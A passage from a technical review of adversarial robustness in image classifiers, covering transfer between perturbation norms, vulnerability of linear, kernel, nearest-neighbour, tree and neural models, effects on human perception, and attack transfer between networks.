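The claim that data cause vulnerability can mean that the data make robustness impossible. This is true of images spread evenly over the whole space, and of the noisy grey images at budgets above 0.28. There is no sign of this in the distances that Yang and colleagues measured in the four image datasets at their usual budgets, except for a few duplicates with conflicting labels. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 may still have a limit below 100%, since Bartoldson and colleagues judged about 7% of its test images unrecognisable or misleading after an attack at 8/255. Such a limit cannot be detected from the distances between unperturbed photographs, because an attack can make a photograph unrecognisable to people without moving it close to another photograph in the dataset.

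The weaker claim that the data make robustness hard to learn fits CIFAR-10 and SVHN best. Networks can become robust on the training images but much less so on new ones. Ding and colleagues found this gap on CIFAR-10, where robust accuracy was 90.3% on training images and 43.2% on test images. Robust accuracy on test images kept rising as they used more training data, up to the full training set. This supports Schmidt and colleagues' view that robustness requires more data than accuracy does.

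The data may also allow both robust and non-robust solutions, with ordinary training finding a non-robust one. MNIST is the clearest natural example. At a budget of 0.1, one ordinary network tested by Yang and colleagues had 59.8% robust accuracy, and adversarial training raised this to 97.2% without lowering accuracy on unperturbed digits. The restricted ImageNet is similar at its very small budget of 0.005, where robust accuracy rose from 7.9% to 82.3% while ordinary accuracy fell by about three points. Nakkiran's black and white squares are another example, since a rule based on brightness classifies them robustly.

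The right description of a dataset can change with the perturbation budget. Robust solutions exist for MNIST at a budget of 0.1, but at 0.4 a person can turn most digits into other digits by editing the images by hand.

### Conclusions from MNIST that failed on photographs

On MNIST, robustness seems to require almost no loss of accuracy. In the experiments of Ding and colleagues, adversarial training lowered accuracy on unperturbed digits from 99.3% to 99.2%, but on CIFAR-10 it lowered accuracy from 95.0% to 85.4%. More training data stopped helping on MNIST after about 27,000 images, but there was no such plateau on CIFAR-10. The pixel-duplication test suggested that resolution need not affect how much each pixel must change to fool a model, but with real photographs the required change shrank considerably as resolution rose.

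Provable defences also looked more promising on simple digits. One method guaranteed an error of at most 3.0% under attacks of size 0.3 on black-and-white MNIST. The guaranteed maximum rose to 37.7% on the original MNIST, and the guarantee was weaker still on CIFAR-10.

MNIST's advantage comes partly from its nearly black-and-white pixels, since smoothing alone cut robust accuracy from 95.1% to 83.1%. But pixel values cannot explain the whole difference, because even the most smoothed digits were far more robust to perturbations of 0.3 than the original photographs were to perturbations of 8/255.

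## Whether resistance to one kind of perturbation extends to others

Most of the robust accuracies so far are for attacks in the same norm used in training. If every attack exploited the same weakness, training against one norm should also help against attacks in other norms, and against rotations and colour changes.

### Why ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks favour different changes

An ℓ∞ attacker gains most by changing every input a little, and an ℓ1 attacker by spending the whole budget on the few inputs that matter most. If a model's score is a weighted sum of its inputs, an ℓ∞ budget of ε can change the score by at most ε·Σ|wᵢ|, and an ℓ1 budget of ε by at most ε·max|wᵢ|. With 100 inputs, two ways of setting the weights give opposite results:

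| Weights | Largest change, ℓ∞ budget 0.1 | Largest change, ℓ1 budget 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 on a single input, 0 elsewhere | 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.1 on each of the 100 inputs | 1 | 0.1 |

*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) proves that no classifier can resist both attacks in one simple task. In this task, the label y is 1 or −1. One strong feature equals y most of the time, and each of d weak features has mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is proportional to 1/√d.

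Suppose the strong feature is right 95% of the time, and there are 10,000 weak features with η = 0.02. An ℓ∞ attack of 0.04 does not affect a classifier that uses only the strong feature, but an ℓ1 attack slightly larger than 1 reverses its answer. A classifier that adds up the weak features is about 98% accurate, because their sum averages 200 in the right direction with a standard deviation of 100. An ℓ1 attack of 2 changes this sum by at most 2, but an ℓ∞ attack of 0.04 shifts it by 400 and reverses the answer.

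The proof covers every other classifier too. Suppose the ℓ∞ attack shifts all the weak features of an input with label 1 by −2η. The strong feature still indicates 1, but the weak ones now look like those of an input labelled −1. Now suppose an ℓ1 attack of 2 flips the strong feature of an input with label −1. The two perturbed inputs have the same distribution, so no classifier can tell them apart, although their correct labels differ. A classifier's accuracies under the two attacks therefore add up to 100%, and their average is no better than guessing. Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar, slightly weaker conflict between ℓ∞ noise and small rotations or shifts, which can move the strong feature elsewhere in the image.

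In this theorem, both attacks work by reversing a feature that predicts the label. The norm only determines which features are easy to reverse, as the definition of non-robust features by Ilyas and colleagues already implies. Even if two kinds of robustness conflict completely, the vulnerabilities may therefore have a single cause.

### Training against two kinds of attack at once

The conflict is milder on real images. Tramèr and Boneh trained CIFAR-10 networks against ℓ∞ attacks of 4/255, ℓ1 attacks of 2000/255 (about 7.8), or whichever of the two was stronger on each image. The last column counts an image as correct only if the network withstands both attacks on it.

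| Training | No attack | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Against ℓ∞ | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| Against ℓ1 | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Against the worse of the two | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

Resistance carries over in both directions, but much more from ℓ1 to ℓ∞. A full ℓ∞ perturbation has an ℓ1 norm of about 48, six times the ℓ1 budget, so the overlap between the budgets does not guarantee this transfer. Training on both attacks together lowers accuracy against each by four to five percentage points compared with training on that attack alone.

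The jointly trained network also tends to fail against both attacks on the same images. If its successes against the two attacks were independent, it would withstand both on about 41% of images, but the measured figure is 61.1%. Either a shared weakness or a difference between clear and ambiguous photographs would produce this pattern. Tramèr and Boneh suggest an explanation closer to the second.

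Training against ℓ∞ noise gave little resistance to rotations and shifts, and the reverse was also true. With rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 3 pixels, the ordinary network had 5.9% accuracy and the ℓ∞-trained one about 9%. A network trained against rotations and shifts reached about 83%, but scored 0.0% against ℓ∞ noise. Joint training reached 65.7% against both, so one network can learn most of each kind of resistance.

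Tramèr and Boneh tested attacks that combine two perturbations on a single image, using part of one's budget and the remaining fraction of the other's. Mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 noise lowered the accuracy of a network trained against both only from 61.1% to 58.0%, while mixing ℓ∞ noise with rotations and shifts lowered it from 65.7% to 56.0%. They prove that mixing two kinds of pixel noise doesn't strengthen an attack on a linear classifier, so the small drop from mixed pixel noise suggests that the network is nearly linear close to the images, but doesn't by itself show that the two attacks share a cause.

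On MNIST, some resistance that seemed to carry over was overestimated. A network trained against ℓ∞ attacks of 0.3 kept 78.1% accuracy under PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 2, more than a network trained on ℓ2 attacks did, but it kept only 14.0% against an attack that uses only the network's answers and no gradients. Training had made its first layer insensitive to pixel values below 0.3. Most MNIST pixels are 0, so the gradient there is zero and PGD cannot find which pixels to brighten, although brightening a few past 0.3 would change the answer. This problem, called gradient masking, also affected the networks that Tramèr and Boneh trained jointly on ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks. The better of these classified only 52.4% of digits correctly under all three.

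### Warping, weather and coloured shapes

Tests with more kinds of attack show that how much resistance carries over depends on the strength of the attacks used in training. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes and tested them on six attacks absent from training: ℓ1 noise, elastic warping, changes to the image's JPEG coding, fog, snow and striped Gabor noise. A score of 100 means that a network resisted an attack as well as networks trained against it. The training budgets, which limit the size of the perturbations, are on the 0–255 scale.

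| ℓ∞ training budget | None | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score against ℓ∞ | 7.3 | 46.4 | 59.8 | 72.1 | 82.6 | 89.1 | 88.1 |
| Average score, six other attacks | 14.0 | 30.7 | 36.9 | 42.3 | 42.2 | 37.5 | 31.8 |

Mild training on ℓ∞ attacks tripled the average score on the other attacks, but stronger training reversed part of the gain. Accuracy without an attack also fell, from 79.8% at a budget of 8 to 70.8% at 32, but proportionally too little to explain the whole decline in the average score. Testing only at a budget of 4 would have suggested a shared cause, while comparing budgets 8 and 32 would have suggested a conflict between resisting ℓ∞ attacks and resisting the others. Training on ℓ2 attacks gave a higher peak average of 50.7, and adding ℓ∞ attacks raised it only to 50.9.

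*Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) found that training against strong elastic warping generally improved accuracy against strong warping but lowered it against ℓ∞, ℓ2, ℓ1 and JPEG attacks.

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019) revised *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* with new attacks and a simpler measure, the network's accuracy under each attack. The table compares three versions of ResNet-50 with ConvNeXt-V2, a newer and more accurate network that had no adversarial training. The Glitch attack shifts the colours within horizontal bands, and the Kaleidoscope attack lays coloured shapes over the picture.

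| Attack | ResNet-50, ordinary | ResNet-50, ℓ∞-trained | ResNet-50, ℓ2-trained | ConvNeXt-V2, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 0.0% | 38.9% | 34.1% | 0.0% |
| JPEG | 0.0% | 6.9% | 39.7% | 0.0% |
| Snow | 0.1% | 15.6% | 15.4% | 4.0% |
| Elastic warping | 4.4% | 11.8% | 11.9% | 39.1% |
| Glitch | 0.4% | 14.4% | 12.2% | 21.4% |
| Kaleidoscope | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Gabor noise | 0.9% | 1.2% | 2.5% | 23.1% |

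ConvNeXt-V2 has no resistance to ℓ∞ or JPEG attacks, yet it withstands warping, coloured shapes and Gabor noise much better than the adversarially trained networks. A network can therefore have either weakness without the other, which is better evidence that the weaknesses are separate than if resistance failed to carry over in only one direction. ConvNeXt-V2 is also far more accurate on unattacked images (87.3%, against 54.5% for the ℓ∞-trained ResNet). This could explain part of the difference but not all of it, since higher accuracy gave no protection against ℓ∞ noise.

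Localised patches also seem to behave differently from faint noise. *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches* (2020) reports that training on visible patches, placed where they do the most damage, made networks much more resistant to them on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. This training did not lower accuracy on unattacked images, as ℓ∞ training on CIFAR-10 usually does.

### Joint training in 2025 and 2026

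Recent networks still show the gap in robustness between norms. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from RobustBench and found that accuracy under attack in the worst norm was on average 23.5 percentage points lower than under ℓ∞ attack. Models trained on ℓ∞ attacks were consistently weakest against ℓ1 attacks.

Giving a network separate parts for different attacks helps only a little. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) describes a network that sends each image to a suitable mix of specialised subnetworks. On CIFAR-100 it withstood all of the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks on 18.2% of images, compared with 15.2% for MSD, a joint training method from 2019. On 100 ImageNet classes the figures were 39.7% and 35.8%.

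*Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025), the broadest of these studies, used 21 attacks, including blur, fog, colour changes and warping as well as the three norms. Wang and colleagues started with a CIFAR-10 network trained on ℓ∞ attacks and briefly trained it further on one attack at a time. Training on pixel-norm attacks improved resistance to most of the others, while training on most of the others reduced resistance to pixel-norm attacks. The starting point may explain part of this asymmetry, because the network already resisted ℓ∞ noise and further training on fog could easily undo that resistance. Wang and colleagues attribute the loss of resistance to drift in the network's parameters.

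Joint training on all 21 attacks avoided most of that loss:

| CIFAR-10 network | No attack | Average, three norms | Average, 18 other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 82.9% | 31.1% | 35.9% |
| After joint training | 85.3% | 52.9% | 50.7% |

Six ways of choosing or combining the attacks all gave overall averages between 51.2% and 52.1%. When Wang and colleagues added the other attacks group by group, resistance to attacks under the three norms declined slightly but steadily. The kinds of resistance therefore trade off against each other, but only weakly at these budgets.

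### Realistic and unrealistic perturbations

In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) distinguished adversarial examples that are still plausible images, such as a rotated letter, from those that are not, such as a letter covered in faint noise. They made a dataset of the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating each letter by known amounts. Because they knew exactly how the images were generated, they could find the closest realistic image to any adversarial example.

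For ordinary PGD examples, the closest realistic image was almost always the original, so the perturbation had moved the image almost straight out of the realistic set. Random noise would do the same, which makes this result less informative. With the letter and typeface fixed, the recipe for generating images has about six adjustable quantities and the images have 784 pixels, so a random direction would have only about 9% of its length along the realistic set.

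Stutz and colleagues then restricted the attacker to realistic images. The attacker changed the numbers that a generator turns into an image, rather than the pixels themselves. For handwritten characters and clothing, where the true process that generates the images is unknown, they trained a separate generator for each class so that the attack would not change the true label. These attacks were harder to find, but they also succeeded. Some thickened a stroke or removed the tail of an 8.

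The two kinds of example responded to different remedies. As the training set grew from 250 to 40,000 images, the success rate of realistic attacks fell along with the test error. Stutz and colleagues conclude that these examples are ordinary test errors that an attacker has searched for. The success rate of ordinary PGD attacks hardly changed with more data unless the network also had adversarial training. On simple images, an attack of size 0.3 fools nearly every undefended network, so a small improvement could be missed, but the average perturbation size on photographs of faces supported the same conclusion.

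Under ordinary training, more data therefore fixes a network's vulnerability to realistic adversarial examples but not to unrealistic ones, which is the pattern that separate causes would produce. A shortage of data can explain the first vulnerability, but it matters for the second only when the network trains on attacks.

The division helps explain why resistance to noise and resistance to rotation are so independent. But a lack of rotated training examples does not fully explain vulnerability to rotation. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) found that adding randomly rotated and shifted images to the training set gave relatively little protection, while training on the worst cases helped much more. They also found that gradient-based attacks do not reliably find the worst rotation.

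If attacks in different norms all succeed by moving images out of the realistic set, then returning the images to that set should defend against all of them. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) tests a defence that does this by cleaning each image before classification. On CIFAR-10 it kept 65.1% accuracy under ℓ1 attacks of size 12 and 73.6% under ℓ2 attacks of size 1, though its designers had not prepared it for either. This is the broadest carry-over between norms in any of these experiments, provided the attacks were strong enough, which is a concern because defences that process the image first are especially prone to gradient masking. The same defence should do little against rotations, because a rotated photograph is already realistic. Testing that prediction would help to separate the two weaknesses.

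### Other reasons for limited carry-over

On CIFAR-10, the jointly trained networks of Tramèr and Boneh reached 100% accuracy on their training set but had difficulty with new images. This suggests that the networks were large enough to learn both defences and that joint training fell short for another reason. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that, under attacks in several norms, the error falls as the training set grows or as the pattern that identifies the class becomes stronger. Too little data could therefore make two kinds of resistance look incompatible when they are not.

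The training procedure can also miss a solution that exists. Rotating or shifting a CIFAR-10 image leaves easily visible black areas at its edges. A simple program could send images with these areas to the rotation-trained network and all others to the ℓ∞-trained one. Tramèr and Boneh point out that this would achieve the best possible average accuracy over the two attacks, about 77%. Their network trained on both attacks averaged 73.0%.

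Partial carry-over of resistance is equally ambiguous, because the gains that Kang and colleagues measured from mild ℓ∞ training could reflect a general loss of sensitivity rather than a shared cause. General insensitivity does not explain ConvNeXt-V2, which resists warping but not noise, or the rotation-trained network, which resists rotations but not noise. The case for separate causes is therefore strongest when faint pixel noise is compared with changes such as rotation or warping. It is weak for ℓ∞ and ℓ1 noise, because a single mechanism that reverses different features under different norms would produce the same results.

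## Vulnerability from linear models to vision transformers

If adversarial vulnerability had a single cause, every vulnerable model would have it. Most of the experiments so far used deep networks, which may have nearly all the proposed causes. Simpler models have fewer of them, so attacks on simple models can show which causes are not needed.

### Linear classifiers

A two-class linear classifier gives an image x the score w·x + b and answers with the sign of that score. If the correct label y is 1 or −1, the margin y(w·x + b) is positive when the answer is right. A perturbation δ changes the margin by y·Σwᵢδᵢ. When no pixel may change by more than ε, each term in this sum is lowest at δᵢ = −yε·sign(wᵢ), where it equals −ε|wᵢ|. The attacker can therefore lower the margin by at most

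ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁

and needs an ℓ∞ budget equal to the margin divided by ‖w‖₁ to reach the boundary.

An MNIST digit has 784 pixels. Suppose a logistic regression classifier's weights each have a magnitude of 0.05, so ‖w‖₁ is 39.2, and it classifies a digit correctly with a margin of 4, or 98% confidence. An adversarial perturbation of 0.10 per pixel brings the digit to the decision boundary. At 0.25 per pixel, the margin falls by 9.8 to −5.8, and the classifier is more than 99% confident in the wrong answer. Random noise that moves every pixel up or down by 0.25 typically changes the score by only 0.35, because most of the changes cancel out. If the attacker must keep pixel values between 0 and 1, black pixels can only brighten, which roughly halves the attack's effect, but a perturbation of 0.25 still flips the answer.

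Goodfellow and colleagues raised the error of logistic regression on real 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99% at this budget. Logistic regression has no hidden layer, so neither superposition nor depth can explain this result. They also note that a linear model cannot keep its score constant around each training image while giving different images different scores. A deep network can represent such a function, even if ordinary training does not find it.

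Tanay and Griffin argue that the number of pixels alone cannot explain the result, because the score w·x also grows with the number of inputs, so the ratio of the attack's effect to the score stays the same. They enlarged the 3s and 7s from 28 to 200 pixels wide and trained a linear classifier at each size. Fooling the classifier on 99% of digits took an ℓ2 perturbation of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones, or about 0.16 per pixel in both cases.

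*Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) isolates the tilt of the boundary as a cause. Pixels at the edge of an MNIST image are always black, so extra weights on them do not change the score of any natural digit. But if 100 of these pixels each have a weight of 0.5, brightening each by 0.25 adds 12.5 to the score. As the added weights grew, the classifier became more vulnerable, even though its accuracy and the data stayed the same. Smaller weights make a classifier less vulnerable. *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2018) reports that limiting ‖w‖₁ can help a linear classifier's robustness carry over to new digits.

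### Kernel machines

A kernel machine scores an image by its similarity to the training images. With the common radial basis function kernel, the score is

f(x) = Σ aᵢ · exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) + b

where γ determines how quickly similarity fades with distance. The score is not linear, but it has a gradient that an attacker can follow. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, used gradients to evade support vector machines and neural networks that detect malware in PDF files.

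Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, compared seven models that tell handwritten 2s from 6s. For each of 100 digits, they looked for the smallest perturbation that would cause a misclassification, using four different norms. The radial kernel machine was apparently the hardest to fool, and a small neural network was in between. Boosted trees and random forests were the easiest to fool in every norm, despite test errors of only 0.25% and 0.20%. The kernel machine and the neural network may be easier to fool than this ranking suggests, because Kantchelian and colleagues could compute the exact smallest perturbation for the trees but had only approximate searches for these two.

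More recent evidence also favours kernel machines. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) finds them more robust than ordinary neural networks and about as robust as adversarially trained ones.

Some kernels still produce fragile classifiers. When a very wide network's weights barely move during training, its predictions approach those of a kernel method. The kernel, called the neural tangent kernel, compares two images by how a change in the weights would affect the network's output on each. In *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, Tsilivis and Kempe (2022) used this kernel to calculate adversarial examples without training a network, and the examples fooled real networks trained in this way. They also split the kernel into its component features and found some that were useful but not robust. A model can therefore rely on non-robust features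 even if it never learns a representation of its own.

### Nearest-neighbour classifiers

A nearest-neighbour classifier stores the training images and gives a new image the label of the closest one. It has no layers and is not trained by gradient descent. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, attacked a smoothed version so that they could use gradients. This version counts the label of every training image, with less weight for more distant images.

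Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*, found the exact smallest perturbation instead. To fool the classifier, the attacker must bring an image z closer to some training image xⱼ of a wrong class than to every training image xᵢ of the right one:

‖z + δ − xⱼ‖² ≤ ‖z + δ − xᵢ‖²

The squared length of δ appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

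2δ · (xⱼ − xᵢ) ≥ ‖z − xⱼ‖² − ‖z − xᵢ‖²

This condition is linear in δ, so small changes add up as they do in a linear classifier, with xⱼ − xᵢ in place of the weights. A standard solver finds the shortest δ for each xⱼ, and the attacker keeps the shortest one. On MNIST, the average ℓ2 length of this δ was 1.49. It was 1.62 for the smoothed attack and 1.85 for moving straight towards a nearby image of another class, so these weaker attacks would have overestimated the classifier's robustness by 8% and 24%.

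Under ℓ∞ attacks of size 0.1, the nearest-neighbour classifier had an error of 27.1% on MNIST, against 81.7% for a small convolutional network. Part of this gap may be specific to that network, since the ordinary network Yang and colleagues tested at the same attack size had an error of about 40%. On Fashion-MNIST the errors were 78.3% and 81.9%, so a classifier with no learned parameters was almost as fragile as a neural network. The nearest-neighbour classifier also had a much higher error without an attack, at 23.5% against 9.4% for the network.

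*Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2017) shows how uncertain labels can cause this fragility. It considers a classifier that takes a vote among the k nearest training examples, in a region where either of two labels can occur. If k stays fixed as the training set grows, the smallest successful perturbation shrinks to zero, because arbitrarily close to any point there will eventually be k neighbouring examples that all have the less common label. Accuracy can remain high. If the best possible classifier has an error of 5%, the single-neighbour rule approaches 90.5% accuracy but has no robustness wherever labels are uncertain.

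A k-nearest-neighbour classifier becomes as robust as the most accurate possible classifier if k grows at least as fast as √(d·n·log n), for n examples in d dimensions. Ignoring constants, this is about 23,000 neighbours for MNIST, which has about 6,000 training images per digit.

The theorem suggests removing training examples that lie close together but have different labels. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, deleted as few examples as they could so that any two with different labels were at least 2r apart, where r is the size of attack the classifier should withstand. This consistently made nearest-neighbour classifiers, decision trees and random forests more robust, so nearby examples with different labels seem to contribute to the vulnerability of all three. These examples are not necessarily mislabelled, since the method also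 deletes correctly labelled examples near a class boundary.

### Decision trees

A decision tree compares one pixel at a time with a threshold until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. Small changes have no effect unless a pixel crosses a threshold, so the tree has no useful gradient. Papernot and colleagues instead searched for a nearby leaf with a different answer and changed only the pixels tested on the way to it, a tiny share of the image.

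An exact attack is also possible. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) explain in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* that each leaf of a decision tree corresponds to a box that limits some pixels to certain intervals. The smallest ℓ∞ perturbation that reaches a leaf is the largest distance by which any pixel lies outside its interval, and the attacker picks the nearest leaf with a wrong answer. The problem is much harder for boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many trees, but solvers can still handle practical models. The table gives the average smallest ℓ∞ perturbation.

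| Dataset | Ordinary boosted trees | Robustly trained boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.011 | 0.264 |
| MNIST, only 2s and 6s | 0.057 | 0.313 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.014 | 0.091 |

On MNIST, ordinary boosted trees fail under perturbations of less than 3/255. The placement of thresholds probably explains much of this. The background of a digit is exactly 0, so a threshold of 0.01 separates ink from background about as well as one of 0.5. Ordinary training therefore scores the two thresholds about equally, while robust training chooses each split by its worst-case result under attack.

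Kantchelian and colleagues use decision trees as evidence against the linear explanation, because trees are extremely non-linear yet easier to fool than neural networks. Boosted trees still add up many small steps, but a single tree doesn't, and its prediction can change when one pixel crosses one threshold.

They also trained boosted trees on digits in which an attacker had changed up to 28 pixels. The new model was harder to fool in ℓ0 than any of the other models, but easier to fool in ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ than the original boosted trees. So robustness in one norm can fail to carry over to others even in models that aren't neural networks.

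The perturbations also look different for different models. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) shows that attacks on nearest-neighbour classifiers start to turn MNIST digits into digits of the target class. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) finds no such change in attacks on boosted trees, even robustly trained ones.

### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

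A convolutional network applies the same small filters across an image, while a vision transformer lets each patch of the image draw on information from all the others. Early studies disagreed about which is more robust. *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021) attributes the apparent advantage of transformers to unfair comparisons, in which the networks differed in size and training as well as design. Convolutional networks trained with the transformers' recipe were equally robust to adversarial attacks.

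*RobustART* (2021) also matched the training conditions but reached the opposite conclusion, that transformers resist adversarial noise better than convolutional networks and natural noise worse. It found that data augmentation usually lowers adversarial robustness, so it left augmentation out of its comparison. The other study trained convolutional networks with the transformers' recipe. Both results could be correct if transformers and convolutional networks respond differently to the same recipe.

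Comparing the robustness of different architectures also requires matching attacks. Stevinson and colleagues' vision transformers kept some accuracy under attack and the convolutional ConvNeXt-V2 kept none, but the attack on ConvNeXt-V2 was twice as large and the datasets were different.

Adversarial training leaves little difference between the designs. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) found no advantage for transformers on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, its best transformer reached 38.61% robust accuracy, barely above the previous record of 38.14%. The training recipe matters here as well. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) reports that adversarial training works better with weaker augmentation than the strong augmentation usually used for transformers.

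Models that use attention instead of convolution are still vulnerable, so convolution is not necessary for vulnerability. Both designs may have superposition, but reducing the overlap between class directions in Stevinson and colleagues' transformers did not make those models more robust.

### People and primate neurons

A perturbation that changes everyone's answer also changes the true label, so it is not an adversarial example in the usual sense. Limiting viewing time is one way to avoid this problem, because the same person's answer without the limit can serve as the correct one. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) made perturbations that transfer strongly between computer vision models, and adapted the models to imitate the first stages of human vision. The perturbations influenced the answers of people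 who had limited time to view the images.

*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) also reports that subtle perturbations affect people's perception. The effect is much weaker than in an undefended network, which fails almost completely.

Larger effects are possible when a robust network guides the attack. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) used adversarially trained networks to find perturbations that strongly disrupt the category people see, or change it to a chosen one. Researchers had presumed people would be insensitive to perturbations this small. Because people's answers change, these images are closer to the digits that turn into other digits than to ordinary adversarial examples. The study also describes earlier work in which robust networks predicted tiny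 image changes that biological neural sites were unexpectedly sensitive to. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025) extends the use of image perturbations to whole populations of neurons.

Researchers have also tested whether people can tell how a network will label an adversarial image. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that they can, even for images that look like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* finds that agreement between people and networks falls almost to chance when experimenters control the choice of images and answer options. People may have been guessing from superficial cues such as colour. This result does not contradict Elsayed and colleagues, because guessing a network's answer is different from being misled by an image.

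There is no obvious reason for a quirk of one network to affect people, so perturbations that influence both networks and people probably change patterns that both use. This is evidence that some adversarial examples carry class information, but it does not show that most attacks on ordinary networks work this way.

### Causes present in each model class

The table compares four proposed causes that depend on the model. It leaves out non-robust features because Ilyas and colleagues' definition is too broad to distinguish between model classes. If a classifier is accurate but an attack reverses nearly all its answers, the classifier's own score counts as a useful non-robust feature. "Probably" in the table means that the evidence is indirect.

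A single decision tree can have adversarial examples without superposition or a response that adds up small changes, so neither is necessary for every adversarial example. Large class regions are more common, but the brightness classifier for black and white squares also has them and is robust, so they do not by themselves make a model vulnerable.

| Model class | Small changes add up | Superposition | Fits wrong labels | Large class regions |
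|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | present | absent | depends on number of inputs | present |
| Radial kernel machine | depends on kernel width | absent | depends on penalty | not measured |
| Single nearest neighbour | present | absent | present | present |
| Single decision tree | absent | absent | depends on depth | present |
| Boosted trees | present, in steps | absent | depends on training | present |
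| Convolutional network | present | probably present | depends on training | present |
| Vision transformer | probably present | probably present | depends on training | probably present |

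## What the transfer of attacks between models reveals

Many kinds of model are vulnerable, and an attack made on one often works on another that the attacker has never seen. The proposed explanations predict different things about when this will happen and which wrong answer the second model will give.

If a perturbation carries non-robust features of the data, a second network that uses the same features should make the same mistake, such as classifying a cat as a dog. If the perturbation exploits a quirk of one network, other networks should still classify the cat correctly. Superposition predicts that transfer increases as two networks' arrangements of features become more similar, as it did in the toy networks of Stevinson and colleagues, where it rose from 5% to 98%.

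The linear account of Goodfellow and colleagues also predicts that models will share mistakes, because the best perturbation aligns with a model's weights, and models trained for the same task should learn similar weights. Concentration of measure does not predict this, because its theorems guarantee that an adversarial example lies near most inputs but do not specify its direction.

### How many directions two models share

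In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr and colleagues estimated how many attack directions two models share. They treated the loss near an image as linear, so the most effective direction is the gradient. A perturbation at an angle to the gradient has less effect, but it can still succeed if the allowed perturbation is large enough. Suppose a fraction α of the strongest attack's effect is enough to change the model's answer. Then at most 1/α² mutually perpendicular directions can each succeed, because the squared cosines of their angles to the gradient sum to at most 1. If a fifth of the effect is enough, the attacker has 25 such directions.

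*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* first reports results for two fully connected networks trained on MNIST, with perturbations limited to an ℓ2 norm of 5. On average, 44.28 perpendicular directions fooled the first network, and 24.87 of them also fooled the second. Random combinations of the directions fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89% of the time. For a pair of convolutional networks, only 15.18 directions fooled the first, and 2.24 of them also fooled the second.

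The estimate of about 25 shared dimensions therefore applies to one pair of small networks at one large perturbation budget. By the same formula, halving the budget would cut the number of directions to a quarter. The count measures how far an attack can overshoot the boundary, and is weak evidence of how many distinct features the networks share.

For one test image, *PubDef* (2023) used several source models and transfer attacks to generate 264 adversarial examples. About 15 dimensions explained 90% of the variance among them, but many came from the same source model, which alone would make them similar.

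Tramèr and colleagues also found that different models' decision boundaries lie close together in every direction they tried, including towards an ordinary image of another class. For logistic regression on MNIST, the boundary in that direction was about 4 away from the original image, while the gap to other models' boundaries was less than 1. An attack that goes far enough will fool all models with similar boundaries, whatever made those boundaries vulnerable.

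One attack used no model. It shifted handwritten 3s and 7s by a distance of 4 along the line between the average 3 and the average 7, which left a faint trace of the other digit in some images. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional one. Shared data features and near-linear behaviour can each explain these failures, but a quirk of one model cannot.

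### Same mistakes and different mistakes

Many studies count a transfer as successful if the second model gives any wrong answer. This untargeted success rate doesn't show whether the two models made the same mistake. Waseda and colleagues therefore counted separately how often the second model still gave the right answer, gave the same wrong answer as the first, and gave a different wrong answer.

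One experiment attacked a ResNet-18 with 5,000 altered CIFAR-10 images, each aimed at a random target class, and tested the same altered images on a VGG-16, a convolutional network of another design. It then repeated the attack on the ResNet-18 and a DenseNet-121 together.

| Networks used to make the attack | ResNet-18 not fooled | Only ResNet-18 fooled | VGG-16 makes a different mistake | VGG-16 makes the same mistake |
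|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 414 | 3,910 | 250 | 426 |
| ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 | 1,988 | 1,954 | 216 | 842 |

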